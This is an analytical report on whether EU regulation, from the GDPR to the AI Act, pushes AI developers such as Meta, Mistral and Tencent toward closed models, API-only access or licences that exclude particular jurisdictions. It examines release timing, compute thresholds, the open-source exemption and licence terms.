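The method counts any change in behaviour that prices and the model cannot explain as a cost of the GDPR. It also leaves out multinational companies and effects on innovation. Even so, the result is a useful check on the more alarming figures, since a rule can greatly change what firms do without adding much to their costs.

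Recorded losses after the GDPR also need caution, because visitors who refuse tracking disappear from the data even if they keep reading and buying. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) reports that recorded page views and revenue from EU users fell by 12% at 1,084 online firms. The paper separates real losses from missing data, and Johnson's review estimates that the real fall was at least about 0.5%.

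### Why large suppliers gained ground

Four competing explanations have different implications for AI. The first is economies of scale in compliance, since fixed legal costs are a smaller burden for a large vendor. This fits the fall in new apps and the smaller cost increases that Demirer and colleagues found at larger firms, but not a jump in concentration within a week. There is also little sign that costs drove many small vendors out of the European market, since the largest vendor to leave completely had served only 101 of the sites that Johnson and colleagues scanned.

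Websites' own choices explain the sudden jump better. Under the GDPR, a site remains responsible for personal data it hands to a vendor, and Peukert and colleagues note that it may be jointly liable for the vendor's violations. A cautious site therefore has reason to keep a vendor it expects to comply with the law. But it would also keep the vendor that earns it the most money, and researchers cannot separate these motives with the data. Google and Facebook had not joined the advertising industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent, which made them harder to use lawfully. Sites kept them anyway, so product quality probably mattered at least as much as legal safety.

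Another theory is that well-known brands obtain consent more easily. A visitor may agree to share data with Google but hesitate over a company she has never heard of. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this, since concentration rose by 18% on sites that used a known consent tool and by 17% on the others. The test was weak, however, because sites rarely put the list of vendors where visitors would see it, and brand names cannot affect consent if visitors don't know which companies are asking for it.

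The remaining explanation is that firms overreacted to the threat of fines and relaxed when none came. Johnson and colleagues describe this with a simple model. For a site that sells advertising and has no goods to buy in, expected profit is

(1 − 0.04α) × revenue − payments to vendors,

where α is the perceived chance of being caught and fined 4% of revenue. As α rises, the revenue that each vendor brings in is worth less to the site, while the vendor's own costs stay the same. Vendors with high costs lose their place first. In the model these are also the small ones, so concentration increases. When α falls again, the vendors return.

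The model correctly predicts that websites would drop vendors, but it underestimates how many. Under its formula, a publisher with 14 or 15 vendors would drop only 2% to 4% of them even if it were certain of being fined, compared with the 15% that websites dropped. Shops with thin profit margins would react more strongly. The model also leaves out the GDPR's alternative maximum fine of €20 million, which is 20 years' revenue for a site that takes in €1 million a year. Small sites may have feared ruin, however unlikely, more than losing 4% of their revenue.

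Their fear turned out to be exaggerated. By September 2022, a public tracker listed 1,279 GDPR fines, according to Johnson's review. Most were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to big technology companies. Regulators did not fine the web technology industry until the end of 2020.

The timing of the recovery supports this explanation. Websites whose users lived in countries with lenient regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July 2018, while those facing strict regulators took until the end of the year. The measure of strictness is rough because it comes from a 2008 survey. Johnson's review provides better support, reporting that vendor use fell and concentration rose again when the French regulator set websites a new deadline in April 2021.

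Overreaction cannot fully explain the cuts, because only a third of the broken links had returned by the end of 2018, and much of that recovery came from links to vendors that the sites had not used before. The fall in cloud storage, meanwhile, grew larger over the GDPR's first two years. A firm that has deleted old records and redesigned its databases has little reason to undo the work, whereas a website can add a vendor back in an afternoon.

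### Where the analogy with AI models fails

These studies show how sites chose between large and small sellers of hosted services. Peukert and colleagues explain that web technologies usually run on the vendor's hardware, unlike older software that customers installed themselves. Almost every vendor was therefore selling something like API access. This makes the studies informative about competition between closed AI developers, but they don't directly show whether a developer would stop publishing its weights, because none of them covered a choice between API access and open weights.

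The closest equivalent to open weights would be a visitor-counting program that a site downloads and runs on its own server. Such a program need not contact an outside company, so a site that switched to one would appear in the data as having dropped a vendor. Some of the 15% fall could therefore come from sites switching to software they run themselves rather than giving up the service altogether, but the vendor counts would look the same either way.

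The GDPR also has no equivalent of the AI Act's open-source exemption. A vendor could not reduce its GDPR duties by giving its product away, whereas the company behind the language model Alder can avoid some paperwork under the AI Act by publishing the weights under a free licence. Evidence from the GDPR therefore cannot show how many developers would publish weights to avoid paperwork. It also cannot show how many would withhold them because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is harder to monitor once its weights are public.

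The two laws also require different things. The GDPR requires firms to collect and share less personal data, and a website can partly comply by cutting links to vendors. The AI Act requires developers to test and document their models and, in many cases, to give more information to the firms that build on them, and using fewer suppliers does not help a developer write the technical documentation.

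The two laws also place liability on different parties. Under the GDPR, a website shares responsibility for what its vendors do with visitors' data. Under the AI Act, if Alder's developer fails to write the model's technical file, the developer is responsible, not the hospital in Lyon that uses the model. The hospital therefore has less reason to avoid a small developer than a website had to avoid a small advertising company. It may still prefer a supplier that is unlikely to be ordered off the market.

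The GDPR may even favour open weights for the hospital. Using an API sends patients' letters to another company, which the hospital must vet and bind by contract. Running Alder on its own machines avoids this. A small clinic without the staff to secure such machines might still prefer a large supplier, but the shift towards big vendors that researchers saw on the web could be weaker here or even reversed.

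The figures for apps do not transfer well either. Millions of apps earn almost nothing, so a few days of legal work can make an app not worth keeping. A general-purpose model costs far more to build, so compliance is a much smaller part of the decision to release it. The app figures are more relevant to the smallest AI releases, such as a model from a university group that expects no income. But those releases are also the most likely to qualify for the open-source exemption, so it would be a mistake to apply the 47% fall in new apps to open models.

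### What carries over

The GDPR finding most likely to hold for AI is that uncertain buyers turn to large suppliers. This can happen even when compliance costs are low, as long as customers fear trouble and cannot easily judge which supplier is safe. Many firms buying API access or choosing a host for an open model are in that position. The GDPR evidence suggests that buyers can shift within days of a deadline, before small suppliers have gone out of business, and that a large supplier can gain market share even as it loses customers.

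Small developers may also overestimate their legal risk, as small websites seem to have done under the GDPR. The AI Act's fines have a similar structure, and their €15 million ceiling is 1.5 times the annual revenue of a laboratory that brings in €10 million. The Commission could reduce the fear by showing early how it will treat honest mistakes by small firms. Failing to enforce the law would also reduce the fear, but it would undermine the law's purpose.

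Early effects may fade, so the first months after a deadline are a poor guide to the long run. If a developer held back its weights in the summer of 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, it may have been waiting to see what the AI Office would do. It could still publish them later, though an open model that arrives a year late has lost much of its value to users. Developers cannot take back published weights, so caution about a new law is likely to lead first to delayed or closed releases, some of which may be temporary.

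How long the effects last will depend partly on enforcement. Under the GDPR, national regulators differed in resources and strictness, and websites responded to those differences. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, so developers can benefit less from lenient national regulators. If the AI Office enforced the rules weakly, the pressure to comply would fall across the EU, though a single large fine could restore it.

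European rules should spill over to other countries more with open weights than they did with websites. A website could show different versions of a page to visitors in different countries, and many did. Johnson and colleagues found that three months after the GDPR deadline, sites with a small share of EU users loaded about six more vendors for an American visitor than for a French one. A company selling API access can also treat customers differently by location, but published weights are the same file everywhere. If Alder's developer removes hazardous material from the training data to satisfy European rules, a user in Chicago downloads the same altered model, unless the company trains a second version for the rest of the world.

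## Do compliance costs push developers towards closed products and their own APIs?

For years Meta published the weights of Llama, its main family of language models. In 2026, eight months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, it began keeping its strongest models closed. The timing makes Meta an obvious candidate for a developer that compliance costs pushed towards a closed product.

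Evidence that compliance costs push developers towards closed products and their own APIs comes in three strengths. The strongest is a stated reason, where the developer itself says that compliance influenced the decision. Weaker evidence is consistent timing, where the decision came soon after a legal duty began and went in the direction the duty encourages. The weakest is correlation, where the decision only lines up with a category in the law.

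### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its new models, as a closed product in April. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, but only selected users got a private preview of the API, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the Muse family would also include open models.

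On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger Muse model. Hugging Face (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard free licence that allows commercial use. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3 but still planned to publish those of version 1.2.

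On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, its most capable model. Developers could use it through Meta's own API and coding tool, and it was to power the paid tier of Meta's personal agent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*. Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. Meta had given this model extra safety training because people who download a model run it without the filters on Meta's own services.

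In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that the company would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities". "Capabilities" could mean that a stronger model is more dangerous or that it is worth more to Meta, but neither reading involves the cost of complying with a law.

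### Why the split looks like a response to the AI Act

The open-source exemption covers only freely licensed models below the systemic-risk line. Meta published a weaker model and kept a stronger one closed, which Constantin describes as the split the exemption is built around. The subheading of *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) goes further, presenting the model as a way to take advantage of the exemption.

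The exemption can give a developer a reason to publish a smaller model, but no reason to keep a larger one closed. If Meta trained Muse Wonder with more than 10^25 operations, as seems likely for a model of its class, the company has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

Compliance could therefore explain Meta's choice for Muse Wonder only through the duties that are harder to meet once the weights are public. The extra testing costs too little to matter to Meta, which paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data firm Scale AI. Legal risk is a more plausible explanation, because Meta could be fined up to several billion dollars and would remain responsible for reducing risks from copies it could not change. Meta's lawyers may have raised this, but Wang did not mention it.

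### Does Muse Spark Open qualify for the exemption?

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size but not the computing power behind it. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which only 42 billion are active for any one token, so the usual estimate of 6 × N × D uses the smaller number. Training crosses the systemic-risk line when

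D = 10^25 / (6 × 4.2 × 10^10) ≈ 4 × 10^13,

or about 40 trillion tokens. Meta said that it trained the earlier Llama 4 family on more than 30 trillion, so 40 trillion is plausible but not certain. Muse Spark Open could fall on either side of the line, especially since later training and synthetic data also count towards the total.

The licence gives a clearer answer. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, lists its main terms, which can be set against the Commission's guidelines:

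| Term of the Muse licence | Likely effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months | Disqualifies the model |
| Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label | Probably none, since licences may require credit |
| No military or critical-infrastructure uses | Uncertain, since only proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable |

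The first term closely resembles two of the Commission's examples of disqualifying terms: a cap on users and a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Lambert (2026), who analyses open models, puts the revenue limit at $20 million a month in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, but either figure would disqualify the model. He also considers the licence far from open source because users must accept a list of permitted uses.

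Muse Spark Open therefore almost certainly has to complete the full paperwork, and the reports that link it to the exemption are mistaken. The exemption was available only if the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. In that case, Meta could have qualified by reusing the Apache licence it had chosen for Glimmer two months earlier, but it preferred a clause that lets it charge large hosts. A single hosting agreement could easily be worth more than the exemption saves.

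Glimmer is the one Muse release that probably qualifies. With 30 billion parameters, it would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold, and its licence is free. But Meta had other reasons to publish it. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* points out that many companies and individuals want to run models locally for privacy and control over their data, and Glimmer is small enough to run on a single graphics chip.

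### Did closure follow the law?

Developers mostly closed their best models before they could foresee compliance duties, which suggests that compliance costs did not cause most of the closures. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, and Google kept its Gemini models closed from their launch in 2023. OpenAI even moved towards openness after the duties began on 2 August 2025, publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, three days later.

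Meta is the exception, because it changed course after the duties began, but other things changed in the same months. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says critics had accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark answers. In June 2025 Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, put Wang in charge and began hiring researchers for hundreds of millions of dollars. Having just spent so much to catch up with OpenAI, Meta had an obvious reason to sell the result rather than give it away.

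The start of enforcement on 2 August 2026 offers a second test, because developers that feared fines should have become more cautious around that date. Meta was at its most closed in April, before the Commission could fine anyone. It published Glimmer eight days after enforcement began and Muse Spark Open in October. Only Meta's indecision over Muse Spark 1.3 in September is consistent with waiting to see what the AI Office would do, and it may equally have been waiting to see how the model sold.

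This test has a weakness, since companies plan releases months ahead and could have reacted to the law before it took effect. A cautious company would then release closed models at first and open ones once the rules became familiar. Meta's sequence of releases also fits this explanation, but that is weak evidence because almost any sequence would fit it.

### Other reasons to keep a model closed

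Revenue is the simplest alternative explanation for keeping a model closed. Meta earns money from Muse Wonder through an API, a coding tool and a paid agent. It also wants to earn from the agent's free users. Reece (2026), in *Muse’s mission*, quotes Zuckerberg's plan to profit "by taking a small fee from transactions". If Meta released the weights, another company could build a rival agent on Muse Wonder and collect the fee on that agent's transactions.

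The same motive explains why Meta was willing to publish Muse Spark Open. Lambert places it near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind two other Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Customers could already download something as good, so Meta could not charge much for exclusive access. He ranks Muse Wonder with the strongest closed models from OpenAI and Google, behind only Anthropic's. In terms of the earlier inequality, API access was worth little more than open weights for the first model and far more for the second. That difference is enough to explain why Meta treated the two models differently, even if the relative burden is zero.

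Fear of copying also gives developers a reason to keep models closed, because competitors can build directly on published weights but can only distil from a closed model's outputs. Meta does not seem worried about copying of its second-best model. According to Kitson, Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes that. Wang also argues that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American, which is a reason to publish a good model but not necessarily the best one.

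Misuse is half of Wang's stated explanation. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its own safety framework, which suggests that safety played some part in its choice of what to publish. But Meta had yet to publish the full evaluation report on the day of release, so outsiders could not check how close the model came to the thresholds or whether Muse Wonder would have failed to meet them.

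This explanation is also the hardest to separate from compliance. If Meta's tests had shown that Muse Wonder could help attackers, withholding the weights would have been both a safety decision and a way to comply with Article 55. We could attribute the decision to the law only if we knew that Meta would otherwise have published the weights.

Serving costs don't adequately explain why developers keep models closed, because a company that offers API access pays for the chips, while users of open weights pay for their own. When Meta offers a free agent, it pays those costs before it earns anything. However, high hardware requirements make publishing weights less of a threat to API revenue. Muse Spark Open needs about a terabyte of memory, and Meta demonstrated it on two top-end Apple desktop computers. Most customers will pay somebody to run such a model, and the licence gives Meta a claim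 on the larger hosts.

### Developers that comply and still publish

When the AI Act's duties began in August 2025, the Commission's list of Code of Practice signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing does not predict how a company releases its models. Anthropic publishes no weights. Google and OpenAI publish the weights of weaker models but keep their flagships closed, much as Meta now does, while the French company Mistral publishes the weights of its flagship.

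Mistral's latest flagship is the strongest counter-example to the idea that EU duties force developers to close their models. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Assuming each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, after about 76 days. That would not be unusually long for a flagship's training run. Mistral may therefore have published the weights of a systemic-risk model less than three months after the Commission gained the power to fine it.

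Mistral released the weights despite a known risk. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), the company said it had noticed since the preview that the model might make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months. Those improvements will not reach downloaded copies unless users install a new version.

However, Mistral opened a public preview through its API on 6 October and did not publish the weights until 29 October. On 9 October, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that Mistral's documentation still marked both the weights and the licence as "coming soon". A developer that needed more time to test altered copies would also offer API access first and a download later.

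Mistral gave a different reason, saying that it spent the three weeks on further training and acting on customer feedback. The results support this. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, rose from 28% to 41%, while its refusal rate for harmful cyber requests rose only from 95% to 97%. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that early testers had asked for more control over how long the model reasons, which the new version provides.

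The law gives little reason to think paperwork delayed the weights, because Mistral's paperwork was already due when it opened the API on 6 October. Only tests specific to open weights could have waited until the weights' release on the 29th. Mistral had also said from the start that it would release the weights at the end of October, and it did.

The licence change is more revealing. Mistral released the previous model under Apache 2.0, but anyone who sells API or hosted access to models now needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4, whatever their revenue. KIberblick compares this with the licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which requires such an agreement only above $20 million in group revenue. Like Meta, Mistral chose a term that probably rules out the exemption. Three developers on three continents have now adopted similar clauses,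 and Lambert attributes such clauses to developers wanting a share of what hosts earn.

Chinese laboratories face the same EU duties when they put a model on the European market, and they release much of their best work as open weights. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western open-weight model. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, by early November. The Chinese laboratories may expect the Commission to have trouble collecting fines from them, which Mistral, based in Paris, cannot count on. If so, the Chinese laboratories' openness shows only that weakly enforced duties do not push developers to close their models.

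Mistral and the Chinese laboratories do not disprove the revenue explanation, because laboratories that cannot yet sell the best model have more to gain from getting others to build on theirs. In late October, Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese open models scored 32, while the leading closed models scored 58 and 59.

### Do developers name compliance as a reason?

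Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, came closest to stating a reason. When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, he said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures beyond the scope of the AI Act, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. He also warned that the Code would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

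Kaplan's complaint was about whether advanced models would reach Europe, not whether their weights would be public. Meta was still known for open weights when he made it. The refusal did not reduce Meta's duties under the Act. Muse Wonder is also closed in the United States, where California's rules apply to both downloads and API access. A developer that objected only to European duties could have published the weights under a licence that excludes the EU.

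Meta did not blame the AI Act for the end of its open flagships, which is some evidence that the law was not the reason. It is not proof, since companies rarely admit to withholding a product because they dislike a law. But Meta has loudly criticised European regulation, and blaming the Act would have helped that campaign. Wang instead gave reasons that invite criticism of Meta itself, five weeks after Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Zuckerberg may have meant models that nobody outside a company can use, which would make the two positions compatible.

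| Decision | Grade as evidence of a compliance effect | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark closed, April | Consistent timing | Came after the duties began, but also after Meta rebuilt its laboratory |
| Muse Glimmer under a free licence, August | Consistent timing, towards openness | Fits the exemption, but the saving is tiny |
| Muse Spark 1.3 weights undecided, September | Consistent timing | Came a month after enforcement began, with no reason given |
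| Muse Wonder closed, October | Mere correlation | Rivals closed their best models before the duties existed |
| Muse Spark Open published, October | Mere correlation | The licence almost certainly fails the exemption |
| Mistral Large 4 weights delayed, October | Mere correlation | The API release had already triggered the paperwork |

No decision in the table gets the top grade. Better evidence would come from internal documents, from securities filings (companies can be sued if these mislead investors), or from a survey like the one of German app developers after the GDPR. No one has done a comparable survey of developers of open-weight models.

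Such a survey would matter most for small laboratories. Meta and Mistral can pay for lawyers and testers, so their decisions reveal little about start-ups that cannot. Start-ups usually don't announce that they have dropped a planned open release, whether they sell API access instead or release nothing. The public record consists mostly of released models, so it would miss the developers that compliance costs affected most.

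## Do developers publish weights but keep a jurisdiction out?

From late 2024 until 2026, Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, published weights under licences that gave nobody in the EU the right to use them. Meta set a similar but less strict limit on the Llama models that could interpret images. A firm in Lyon could not lawfully run these models, which a firm in Chicago could download for free. Both companies have since published models without such a limit, Meta with Muse Glimmer and Tencent with its Hy3 language model.

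### What the licences exclude

Tencent began excluding jurisdictions from its model licences in the second half of 2024. Its licence for HunyuanDiT, an image generator released on 14 May 2024, granted rights worldwide, according to a copy in Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices* (2025). In November the company released Hunyuan-Large, a language model that *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead* describes as free for developers outside the EU. In *Hunyuan License?*, forum user Arunderan quotes the December licence for HunyuanVideo, which also excludes the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent repeated all three exclusions for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, a generator of 3D objects, in January 2025 and for HunyuanImage 3.0 that September.

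The HunyuanImage licence grants rights only within a "Territory", defined as the whole world except those three places. This limit also applies to access through a host's API and to the pictures the model generates, so a designer in Seoul may not display a picture that a colleague in Tokyo made with it. Tencent can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of Hong Kong. Tencent gives no reason for the exclusions.

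Meta's limit is narrower. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2 under a use policy that withheld the multimodal models (which accept images as well as text) from "an individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in" the EU. According to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, the download pages on Hugging Face carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) contains the same clause. Both policies exempt end users of products that include the models.

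That exemption is wide. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may have developers in its EU office build products on these models, and may sell those products in the EU.

| Use | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Llama 4 multimodal models |
|---|---|---|
| A Lyon company runs the weights for its own business | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| A Boston company sells a product built on the model in Lyon | Not allowed | Allowed |
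| The Boston company's staff in Lyon work with the model | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A customer in Lyon uses the finished product | Not allowed | Allowed |

### Does AI law explain Meta's exclusion?

In July 2024, before releasing its multimodal models, Meta said it would keep them out of the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the dispute was about the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out. In June it was ordered to pause training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later privacy regulators sent it dozens of questions. Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty* quotes a Commission spokesman's reply that companies are responsible for making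 their services comply.

Meta's other decisions support this account. It still released its text-only Llama models in the EU, although the AI Act doesn't regulate text models more lightly. It also planned to release the multimodal models in the UK, where it saw less uncertainty even though the privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR. A Meta representative complained that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. Meta therefore objected less to the law's requirements than to the uncertainty about how regulators would apply them.

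IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* instead suggests that the AI Act's transparency requirements motivated the later exclusion. But a company trying to escape the Act would probably not let American firms sell Llama products in the EU, because those sales put the model on the EU market and probably leave Meta responsible for it. The clause may have served partly to pressure European governments, since it hurt European developers, who could complain to them, while sparing European consumers.

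### Does it explain Tencent's?

Tencent stated no reason for the exclusions, so the main evidence of its reason is the list of excluded places. Japan and Brazil, which Tencent did not exclude, are useful comparisons.

| Place | Excluded | General AI law in early December 2024 | General data-protection law | Copyright exception covering commercial AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, but no duties yet for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, unless the rights holder opts out |
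| UK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No, parliament passed one on 26 December | Yes | No specific one |
| Japan | No | No | Yes | Yes, a broad one |
| Brazil | No | No | Yes | No specific one |

Safety duties cannot explain why Tencent excluded the UK, which had no general AI law. Data protection law could explain all three exclusions, but it would give Tencent equal reason to exclude Japan and Brazil, which it did not. Copyright is a slightly better explanation because it accounts for Tencent's acceptance of Japan. But it doesn't explain why Tencent accepted Brazil or the United States, where rights holders were already suing AI companies. Tencent's lawyers may have excluded the places where they expected several kinds of legal trouble.

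The kinds of model that Tencent excluded also suggest general caution. A generator of 3D objects falls outside the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, which covers only text, speech, images and video. A model that only translates probably isn't general-purpose either, yet Tencent's small translation model HY-MT1.5-7B also carried an EU block. A company weighing the duties for each model would have treated these differently from a large language model, so Tencent seems to have used a template. However, the HunyuanVideo and Hunyuan 3D 2.0 licences both came months before the Commission published that rule of thumb.

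The ban on using outputs is the best evidence that the AI Act played some part. The Act applies to foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and Tencent's clause prohibits that use. But copyright could also explain the clause, since a picture can infringe wherever somebody displays it. The dates are also consistent with the Act having influenced the EU exclusion, though not the UK one. Tencent's licence was worldwide in May 2024, the Act entered into force in August, and the EU exclusion had appeared by November.

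Copyright could become a stronger reason to keep models out of the EU. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for barring models from the EU market if their training did not comply with EU copyright rules, even if they were trained elsewhere. The report is not binding, and the Commission has not proposed a law to implement it. If such a law were adopted, a developer that could not account for its training data would have to keep its model out of the EU, regardless of its safety record.

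### Why Tencent let Europe back in

Tencent published a preview of Hy3 under its own licence on 23 April 2026, according to its *Hy3 preview*. The full version followed on 6 July under Apache 2.0, which has no territorial limit. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the change removed geographical restrictions that had hindered adoption. In a discussion on the model's download page, Tencent's *Hy3*, a European user thanked the company for listening to feedback and dropping the "EU license blocks".

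Tencent's timing was the opposite of what one would expect if the cost of safety duties had caused the exclusion. It shut out the EU before the duties for general-purpose models applied, then returned eleven months after they began and less than four weeks before the Commission could start imposing fines. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and by the summer Tencent was working with the South Korean company Cafe24 to offer Hy3 through its platform.

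Uncertainty fits this sequence better. In 2024 nobody knew what the EU would demand of an open model. By 2026 the Commission had published its guidelines, the Code of Practice and a template for the training-data summary, so Tencent could estimate the cost of entry. For Hy3 it was probably low. The model has 295 billion parameters, but only 21 billion are active for any one token, so its training would cross the systemic-risk line only at

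D = 10^25 / (6 × 2.1 × 10^10) ≈ 7.9 × 10^13,

or about 79 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the 30 trillion that Meta reported as a minimum for Llama 4. If Hy3 stayed below the line, the Apache licence probably brings it within the open-source exemption. Tencent's older licences would not have qualified, because they made companies with more than 100 million monthly users ask for permission.

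European users had also become more valuable. Other Chinese laboratories were already competing for them without territorial limits. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* notes that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 for commercial use "without geographic restrictions". In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed export controls on an Anthropic model, which reminded European firms that they could suddenly lose API access to a foreign supplier's models. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary by Zhang Ying, describes European companies turning to Chinese open weights partly for that reason and partly for their price. A Chinese developer that excluded the EU that summer was therefore turning away companies that wanted open weights like its own.

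Tencent (2026) reports that Hy3 received 68 times as many API calls as its predecessor and within a week led the usage ranking of OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. These figures do not measure the effect of the licence, because Hy3 was also a better model, cheap to use through the API and free for a time in one of Tencent's products.

The trade-off between adoption and legal risk can be written down for Alder. Suppose, with invented figures, that its Canadian developer expects European users to bring in consulting work worth €0.5 million. EU paperwork would cost €50,000, and the company fears the maximum fine of €15 million, to which it assigns a probability q. Excluding the EU pays if

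€50,000 + q × €15 million > €0.5 million,

which is true when q is above 3%. At 1% the expected cost is €0.2 million and the company stays. At 5% it is €0.8 million and the company leaves. Halving the cost of the paperwork would barely move the 3%, whereas clear guidance on what the Commission will punish could easily bring q below it. The sum also assumes that exclusion removes the legal risk entirely, and that depends on who becomes the provider.

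### Who becomes the provider after an exclusion

Suppose Alder's developer excludes the EU, and a software company in Boston builds Alder into a tool for summarising doctors' letters, which it sells to the hospital in Lyon. Under the European Commission's guidelines, responsibility then moves in four steps:

1. The developer supplied Alder to the Boston company outside the EU, so Alder was not yet on the EU market.
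2. When the Boston company sells its tool in Lyon, Alder enters the EU market as part of it.
3. Alder's developer would normally be the model's provider from then on, although it sold nothing in the EU itself.
4. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including inside other firms' products, the Boston company becomes the provider of Alder as well as of its own tool.

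The Boston company now owes the duties in Article 53. It must describe how Alder's developer trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of training data it has never seen. Only the developer has that information, and after the exclusion the developer has no duty under the Act to share it. With Alder Max, the Boston company would also have to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The guidelines limit a firm's duties to its own changes if it becomes a provider by retraining somebody else's model, but they set no such limit if it becomes one because of an exclusion.

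The sale in Lyon would also break Alder's licence, so a careful company would choose another model or ask the developer for permission. If the developer agreed, it could hardly claim to have excluded Alder from the EU. The burden therefore falls mostly on companies that did not read the licence or hoped to break it unnoticed, and they are unlikely to produce good documentation.

Tencent's wording probably meets the Commission's test, since it rules out any use or distribution in the EU. Meta's probably does not, because it expressly permits foreign firms to sell products containing Llama in the EU. Meta's clause kept European developers away from the weights but relieved Meta of few obligations under the AI Act.

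### What an exclusion does to the exemption

Excluding a jurisdiction can also disqualify a licence from the open-source exemption. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms does not include territorial limits, but the Commission gives country of origin as its example of unfair discrimination in access checks. A licence that gives people in the EU no rights can also hardly count as free there.

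This makes the exclusion risky for Alder's developer. If the exclusion is clear enough, the developer has no obligations to the EU. If the Commission finds it unclear, for instance because the company sells support to European customers, the developer becomes the provider of a model without a free licence and must do all the paperwork it would have avoided by publishing Alder under Apache 2.0.

The Boston company cannot claim the exemption either, because it did not receive Alder under a free licence. An exclusion can thus increase the paperwork the law requires for the same model and assign that paperwork to a firm that cannot do it.

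A developer could lose the exemption by excluding a country outside the EU. Under a strict reading, Alder would lose it in the EU if its licence allowed free use everywhere except South Korea, because not everyone could use the model. The Commission has not settled this case in its guidelines.

### How excluded models get in anyway

A territorial clause does not keep the weights out of the excluded territory. A developer can block European visitors from its download page, as Meta did, but anyone elsewhere can download the weights and upload them to a page without the block. Someone who modifies the model may also drop the clause, deliberately or not, and European users of that version then see an ordinary free licence.

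Developers often drop licence terms when they reuse models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project adopted a model, the project's developers removed restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that adapted models on Hugging Face also tend to have looser licences than the originals, sometimes in apparent violation of the original terms.

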